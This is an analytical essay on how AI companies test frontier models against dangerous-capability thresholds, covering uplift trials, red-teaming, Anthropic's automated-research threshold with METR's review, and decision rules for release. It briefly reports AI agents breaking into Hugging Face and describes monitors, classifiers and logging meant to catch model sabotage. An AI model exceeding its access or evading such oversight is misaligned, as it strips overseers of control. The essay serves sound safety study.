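The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The interval is evidence against very large effects, but it is compatible with effects that many people would call significant help.

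Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

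Trials are also slow. This one included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic was already reporting on Claude Opus 4.6.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, reports very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They even beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, which seems the natural reading.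 If so, a company could find large uplift or hardly any, depending on which part of an attack it tested.

The measure of success can affect a test's result as much as the task does. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains. But when the researchers asked whether it made the plans materially better than public tools did, they confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. They conclude that a company should fix its criteria before the trial starts. Otherwise it could choose the measure that gives the finding it prefers.

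*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam, a new AI model, nor Kimi K3, an existing one, offers material uplift to novices, but the evidence does not support this. Beam's developer gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with one model or the other. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, that it contained a significant outlier and that the results were not statistically significant. A small trial that finds no clear difference is weak evidence that there is none. And since every participant used an AI model, the trial could at best show that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, which could be true even if both were very helpful.

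### Expert red-teaming

Experts who probe a model can follow up a surprising answer or try an approach that no fixed test includes. When they succeed, the result is hard to dispute. OpenAI's specialists let Astra work on the browser and the operating system with almost no human direction, and were not allowed to give it ideas. The resulting attacks worked, so the finding did not depend on how well a benchmark represents real hacking.

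When experts fail to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, the result is much harder to interpret than a success, because it depends on their skill and the time they had. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming as a way to prove that a dangerous ability exists, but they do not think it can show whether a model would reliably help a whole population of non-experts. Different teams can also form different impressions of the same model. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but that it broke into no fully hardened target. OpenAI relied on its own experts' successes against a browser and an operating system, and concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. This was reasonable if those targets really were hardened, because Irregular's failure against other targets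 does not cancel those successes.

### Acting without a firm finding

Anthropic faced an unclear result in May 2025. Its threshold at the time resembled the present one for known weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold, but it expected later models to come close, so it began preparing stronger protections before it knew whether they would be necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and that some outside red-teamers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protections, so it activated them.

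The new measures included classifiers that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The measures also limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, to slow down anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next level of protection. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, did not approach the threshold for these measures, so the tests at that time could still tell the two models apart.

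OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a browser and other tools on a user's behalf. It treated the model as High, which it defined as able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, even though the *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

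The test results mattered more for Astra because OpenAI's Critical level restricts development as well as release. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, its new controls included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI explained on 18 August that detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false; otherwise, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

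OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

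The threshold may not have caused the two-week pause in training. OpenAI later linked the pause specifically to its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It is hard to know whether the company would have paused training for that long over a worrying test result alone. The threshold clearly led to two narrower measures, the extra monitoring and the suspension of work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls.

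On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first time it had given a model that classification. It released Astra two days later, after judging that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

The uncertainty about Astra's cyber abilities lasted less than four weeks, and the precautions gave OpenAI time to resolve it. The uncertainty about biology has lasted much longer. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" for ChatGPT agent, then used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. When it released Astra, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, it was still treating its models as High in biology as a precaution, and said further laboratory trials might change its mind.

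### When no capable model can be ruled out

The rule "act if you cannot rule it out" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues describe the same principle in aviation and nuclear power, where developers often have to assume that a system is unsafe until they have made a convincing case that it is safe enough. The rule also gives companies a reason to test well, because they have to pay for expensive safeguards when a weak test fails to rule out danger. If they only had to act on proof of danger, they could avoid those safeguards by running weak tests. The rule also lets a company act without waiting most of a year for a trial that may turn out to be too small.

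When tests fail to rule out a dangerous ability in a model, that result is informative only if the tests do rule it out in some other models. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has the ability, and that a company's tests fail to rule it out in 95% of models that have it and 20% of models that don't. If the tests fail to rule it out in the new model, the chance that the model has it rises from 30% to 67%. But if models improve until the tests also fail to rule out the ability in 90% of models without it, the same result would raise the chance only to 31%.

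OpenAI has been moving in this direction. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both cybersecurity and biology, a first for its Instant series. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its threshold for accelerated AI research. In February 2026 it said that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

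The safeguards are still useful. If nearly every new model might help a novice make a weapon, it makes sense to apply them to all models by default and spend less effort deciding which ones need them. But the company can no longer use the threshold to tell when a model is much more dangerous, because a model that barely crosses it gets the same label as one that goes far beyond it. The company therefore needs a higher threshold that it can still rule out.

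OpenAI relies on such a threshold in biology. It gave Astra four tests related to the Critical level, such as predicting how mutations would change a protein's function. Astra scored below the cutoff on all of them, coming closest with 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on these fairly constrained problems is unlikely to manage the harder work of designing a new pathogen. That is plausible, and OpenAI ran these tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse. But it admits that the cutoffs were difficult to set, and for three of the four it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results give some reason to think that Astra is below Critical, but much less than a long run of failures at the dangerous task itself would.

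The rule also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to rule out an ability. A strict reading would never let any model through, since even a model that fails 300 times could have a success rate of 1%. If companies read the rule as loosely as Beam's developer read its trial, it would hardly ever require action. How strict to be depends on the consequences of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and on how a company should decide when it has no agreed probabilities. Whatever standard a company chooses, it could publish it before testing begins. For example, it might promise to call an ability ruled out only if a version of the model that does not refuse fails at 300 different tasks, after an outside team has spent a month trying to make it succeed.

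## A threshold followed through: Anthropic's test for accelerated AI research in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast the company's models improve from one year to the next. Testers therefore cannot check it the way they can check hacking ability, by giving a model 300 tasks and counting how many it fails. Anthropic worries about the pace of improvement because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers in its policy before anyone has the safeguards ready. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk was very low, and in November it declared the threshold met.

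### Two ways to meet it

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. One is replacement, where its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that did all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

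The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and also double the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

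A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled rate would produce that gain in a single year.

This demands more of researchers than the word "double" suggests. If compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the requirement at roughly 2.5 to 3 times the ordinary pace. (Cotra works at METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's evidence, but took no part in its main study.) Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

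*pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

so tripling the pace with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra arrives at four to nine times, and then at about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Staff productivity figures therefore don't directly show whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold speed-up of labour would multiply the pace of AI progress by only about 1.75.

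### From February to November

Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

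METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It advised Anthropic to improve the survey and to report more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the effect appears in finished models.

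The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than the best model the company had released. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) gives 85% as the score that marks replacement, about 22 points above Model 2's result.

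Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the confidential version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, since the published wording would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2.

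METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR conducted a larger study. Its staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its figures on training compute and staffing, held about fifteen interviews, and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.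 METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Zinner compared that filing with its two amendments.

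| Date | Anthropic's position on acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. |

In the last version Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

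This is consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, despite an apparent contradiction. Anthropic wrote there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. But the card assesses one model, which Anthropic judged was not close to replacing its research staff. Acceleration is a property of a series of models, including ones that do not yet exist, so the company could expect the series to speed up enough without believing that Mythos 5.2 had met any threshold on its own.

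### What decided the answer

METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that modest changes in the method move it across the threshold or well away from it. The two changes to the baseline in this table are invented to show this effect. The other estimates come from METR and its readers.

| Change to the analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| None (METR's main analysis) | 1.9 |
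| Earlier pace 10% faster | 1.7 |
| Earlier pace 10% slower | 2.1 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Newest unreleased models left out | about 1.7 |
| A one-time jump, then a steeper trend | 1.63 |

The baseline matters because Anthropic's wording calls for the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, while METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 times would then put the earlier pace at about 15.3 points a year. Had the earlier pace been 14.5, less than one point lower, the pace would have doubled and the threshold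 would have been met.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that such causes explained the 2025 speed-up. If that faster pace had lasted for three generations of models with little help from AI, it would have become the baseline under Anthropic's wording, and the measured acceleration would be smaller. But if AI was already contributing a lot before October 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is larger.

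The index of progress adds even more doubt. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Combining them requires assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty. An improvement from 80% to 90% on a test might represent the same progress as one from 40% to 50%, or much more. As Brinsa reports, different assumptions produce estimates of the acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore cannot distinguish a slight acceleration from a near-tripling.

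Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the lower figure may be a poor measure of Anthropic's own progress.

The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, while research includes many tasks that don't have them. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress, yet it did much better on the test of replacing researchers. A company that relied on the index alone could miss an improvement in the abilities that speed up its research.

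Whether to count unreleased models is a simpler choice. Staff can use a model to build its successor months before its release, or even if it is never released, so a threshold about research inside the company should count such models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that counting the newest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace, which a critic could argue from public models alone. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well, and this would fall short of a doubling.

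METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although Anthropic's staff had no consensus and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the acceleration occurred because progress was easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning.

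If METR is right about the 80%, AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and would by itself have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. At 50%, it would have raised the pace to 1.45 times the old one. Neither is a doubling, but Anthropic's wording requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and either share would probably satisfy that. If Anthropic had required AI alone to double the pace, then at an 80% share the total pace would have had to reach 2.25 times the old one.

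### Observed or expected

Without forecasts, Anthropic's decision would have been very close on the published evidence. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true acceleration is above 2, ignoring doubts about the baseline and the index. A company that acted whenever it couldn't rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, would have treated the threshold as met, while one that required a crossing to be more likely than not would have waited. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which standard applies.

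People with the same text and much of the same evidence disagreed. Cotra compared METR's public assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its own finding on the words "or expect" and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

Zinner gives a good reason for allowing forecasts. By the time benchmark results reveal a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is over, so a company that waits for the results will take precautions late. Anthropic's admission that it had previously missed an acceleration supports this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives some support to a forecast of one.

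But the wording sets no time limit on the expectation. Read literally, it would cover a company that expected its research to double in pace ten years from now. Anthropic also hasn't said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders could check a dated forecast much more easily, such as a stated probability that the pace would reach 2.2 times the baseline within six months.

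### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

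Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all, and urged Congress to obtain the full version.

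Anthropic's reason is serious when the evidence describes methods, because rivals could copy what had made a company's research faster, and more of them would reach the threshold. The reason is weaker for a forecast of the overall pace, since knowing that Anthropic expected a figure of 2.2 would not show a rival how to achieve it. It also doesn't explain the August report, because Anthropic could have told the public that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2 without revealing any technique.

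The redactions also make METR's independence and the terms of its study more important, because readers cannot examine the redacted evidence themselves. METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all of this, and none of it suggests that METR's estimate is wrong.

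### After the finding

Anthropic was still developing AI when it found that it had met the threshold. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and kept Model 2 for internal use, but did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose serious risks to investors, which may explain why the finding appeared in a prospectus first.

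Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with unusually ambitious research into defending against the best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or dangerous behaviour by employees or models. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. It will report on this work and have at least one disinterested outside expert review the reports. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as showing that even states could not use the models or steal their weights to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt those measures alone.

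Some of Anthropic's duties depend on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The company must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers such a model and redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. It is unclear whether this rule applies if Anthropic says that its pace of research has met the threshold but that no existing model has. The separate plan for outside review at the threshold partly covers this case.

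Anthropic's promise to delay development is narrower still. It applies if the company has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The November forecast might satisfy the condition of imminent development. But Anthropic would also need to know what its rivals were about to build, and they keep their unreleased models secret too. Another promise requires it to delay until it matches its competitors' precautions, but only if all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments.

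Anthropic declared the threshold met twenty days before its 30 November pause in general releases. Its plan for the threshold does not include such a pause, although the policy allows the company to take precautions it has not promised. Pausing general releases also does not settle how much staff may keep using unreleased models for research, where the acceleration takes place.

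## Choosing a decision rule without agreed probabilities

A company whose model meets a threshold must still decide whether to release it, add safeguards first, or hold it back. Its staff may disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, with no record to settle the matter. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Only some require probabilities, but all require a list of possible outcomes and a value for each.

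### One release decision as a table

The payoffs in this table are invented. They represent benefits to society minus harms, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Model is harmless | Model is moderately dangerous | Model is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 7 | 0 | −300 |
| Hold | −3 | −3 | −10 |

Safeguards cause a loss of 3 points if the model is harmless, because filters block some legitimate users, but they remove 70% of the loss if the model is catastrophic. Holding the model causes a small loss in every state, since people go without a useful tool. A catastrophic model can also do some damage while the company holds it, for example if someone steals it.

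One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option, and that the hard part is choosing among the rest. None of the three options here dominates another, because releasing now is best if the model is harmless, releasing with safeguards is best if it is moderately dangerous, and holding is best if it is catastrophic.

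This depends on which states are in the table. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) warns that omitting states makes some options look dominated when they are not. The case for holding rests entirely on the catastrophic state being a real possibility. If the company deleted the column for that state, releasing with safeguards would beat holding in both remaining states, and the company would discard holding without discussing probabilities.

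### Expected value, maximin and regret

To use expected value, a company multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state and adds up the results. If *v(a, s)* is the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, and *p(s)* is the probability of that state, the rule is

*choose a to maximise Σ p(s) × v(a, s)*

The idea of maximising expected value goes back to the 1700s. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage defended it by proving that people whose choices obey certain axioms act as if they were maximising expected value based on their subjective probabilities.

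Suppose everyone puts the chance of a moderately dangerous model at 10%, and let *p* be the chance of a catastrophic one. The expected payoffs are then

*release now: 7 − 1,010p*

*release with safeguards: 6.3 − 307p*

*hold: −3 − 7p*

The company should release now if *p* is below about 0.1%, release with safeguards if *p* is between 0.1% and about 3.1%, and hold if it is higher. Two colleagues who put *p* at 1% and 5% would disagree about whether to release the model, even if they accepted every payoff in the table.

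The company could avoid the disagreement by treating all three states as equally likely, which would lead it to hold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), rejects this as essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The result also depends on how the company divides the states. If it split the catastrophic state into a pandemic and a cyberattack, the chance of catastrophe would rise from a third to a half.

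The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities, now called maximin, in a 1950 book. A company using it looks at the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

*choose a to maximise min<sub>s</sub> v(a, s)*

The worst payoffs are −1,000, −300 and −10, so the company holds.

Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst cases. He suggested looking instead at regret, the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. Under minimax regret, a company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

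*choose a to minimise max<sub>s</sub> [max<sub>d</sub> v(d, s) − v(a, s)]*

Here *d* runs over all the options, including *a* itself.

| Regret | Harmless | Moderately dangerous | Catastrophic | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 20 | 990 | 990 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| Hold | 13 | 3 | 0 | 13 |

Under minimax regret, the company again holds the model, but for a different reason. Minimax regret counts the loss from holding a harmless model, which maximin ignores, but that loss is only 13 points, compared with 290.

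*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to the related question of how much computing power a laboratory should commit to safety before it knows how productive safety research will be. It compares fixed commitments across a baseline and twelve variations, and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. Such applications are still unusual, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of formal decision techniques for frontier AI as largely untested.

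A company may also be able to choose different options for different users. Manski shows that a planner choosing between two treatments will often reduce the largest regret by giving each treatment to some people. Suppose the company has ruled out releasing now and is choosing between a safeguarded release and holding. The safeguarded release could be up to 10 points better than holding or up to 290 points worse, so under minimax regret the company would give about 3% of users access (10 ÷ (10 + 290)).

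This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. That may be roughly true of fraud, but a single user could start a pandemic. A company would do better to choose users it trusts than to pick 3% at random, and OpenAI did restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Between the worst case and a single probability

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed in 1951 that a decision maker could weigh each option's best case against its worst. With a weight *α* between 0 and 1 on the best case, the rule is

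*choose a to maximise α × max<sub>s</sub> v(a, s) + (1 − α) × min<sub>s</sub> v(a, s)*

At *α* = 0 this rule is maximin. In the example, the company holds until *α* reaches about 0.967, so it would hold even with 95% of the weight on the best case. The rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, so the value of safeguards in the moderately dangerous state could fall from 0 to −299 without changing the company's choice.

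A company may not have one probability but still know something about the range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler dealt with this case in 1989. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, uses a set *Q* of probability distributions that the decision maker takes seriously. The decision maker finds the lowest expected payoff that each option could have under any of them, and picks the option for which this is highest:

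*choose a to maximise min<sub>q∈Q</sub> Σ q(s) × v(a, s)*

Suppose the experts' estimates of *p* run from 0.05% to 2%. All three options do worst at 2%. The expected payoffs there are −13.2 for releasing now, 0.16 for releasing with safeguards, and −3.14 for holding. The company releases with safeguards because that option has the highest worst-case payoff. If the range went up to 5%, the company would hold.

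This rule is the same as expected value when *Q* contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when *Q* contains every possible distribution. Statisticians call it Γ-maximin, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) groups it with maximin and minimax regret as a conservative choice rule. In this example, only the highest probability in the range matters. If 99 experts estimated 0.2% and one estimated 4%, the company would hold because of that one expert, so its choice of whom to consult could decide the outcome.

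Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim presented in a 2001 book, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The company then asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls below the minimum, and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error:

*choose a to maximise h, where the payoff of a stays acceptable for every p within h of the estimate*

Suppose the best estimate of *p* is 1% and the company wants an expected payoff of at least 0. Only releasing with safeguards meets this requirement at 1%, and it does so until *p* reaches about 2.05%, so the company releases with safeguards. If the company would accept −5, releasing with safeguards is acceptable up to about 3.7% and holding up to about 28.6%, so the company holds. The choice here depends on the required payoff, which the theory does not specify.

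Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argues that info-gap is a form of Wald's maximin applied around a point estimate. He says it therefore tests only how an option performs near that estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. In the example, a company using info-gap and requiring a payoff of at least 0 would release with safeguards, but its expected payoff would be about −55 if the true chance of catastrophe were 20%.

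Ben-Haim's defenders reply that the method puts no limit on how large an error the company can consider. But once an option falls below the required payoff, the company ignores how much worse it gets. This matters more for biological attacks, where the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of twenty, than for common kinds of cyberattack, where incident records keep it from being far wrong.

### When a rival releases anyway

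If a rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever the company does, the payoff from holding in the catastrophic state falls from −10 to −400, and releasing with safeguards dominates holding. A company using maximin releases with safeguards, because −300 is the highest of the three worst payoffs. A company using minimax regret does the same, because the largest regrets become 700 for releasing now, 3 for releasing with safeguards and 100 for holding. A company maximizing expected value also releases with safeguards, unless *p* is below about 0.1%, in which case it releases now.

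One changed number has turned the advice from holding to releasing, whatever the rule. If the company is unsure what the rival will do, the rules no longer agree. The catastrophic state then splits in two:

| | Catastrophic, rival holds | Catastrophic, rival releases | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 990 |
| Release with safeguards | −300 | −300 | −300 | 290 |
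| Hold | −10 | −400 | −400 | 100 |

Under maximin, the mere possibility that the rival will release is enough for the company to release with safeguards. Under minimax regret, the company holds, because it would lose much more by releasing a catastrophic model while the rival held than by holding while the rival released. Under expected value, a 50% chance that the rival releases raises the cutoff for holding from about 3.1% to about 8.9%. If that chance is above about three-quarters, the company never holds.

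The −400 for holding also assumes that the rival's model does its 390 points of damage only if the company holds. It would presumably do damage if the company releases too. If the same 390 points come off every option in the catastrophic state, safeguarded release falls to −690 and holding stays at −400. All three rules then give the same advice as before the rival appeared.

A rival therefore changes the decision only if its model does more harm when the company holds than when the company releases. That could happen if a safeguarded model drew users away from the rival's, or helped defenders repair the flaws that the rival's model could exploit. In this example, the difference in harm would have to exceed 290 points under maximin and 277 under minimax regret. Under expected value, the difference needed depends on the chance of catastrophe, and is about 114 points when that chance is 5%.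 Anthropic makes this kind of assumption when it argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The assumption may be correct, but a company that relies on it should explain how releasing its own model would make the rival's less harmful.

### Rules that the companies' clauses resemble

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain clauses that resemble several of these rules. Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their harms, and its risk reports must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. This is closest to expected value, but the policy does not require probabilities or a common scale for benefits and harms, and it does not specify whether to weigh the likely harm or the worst one. Two executives could both follow the clause, one using expected value and the other minimax regret, and reach opposite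 decisions.

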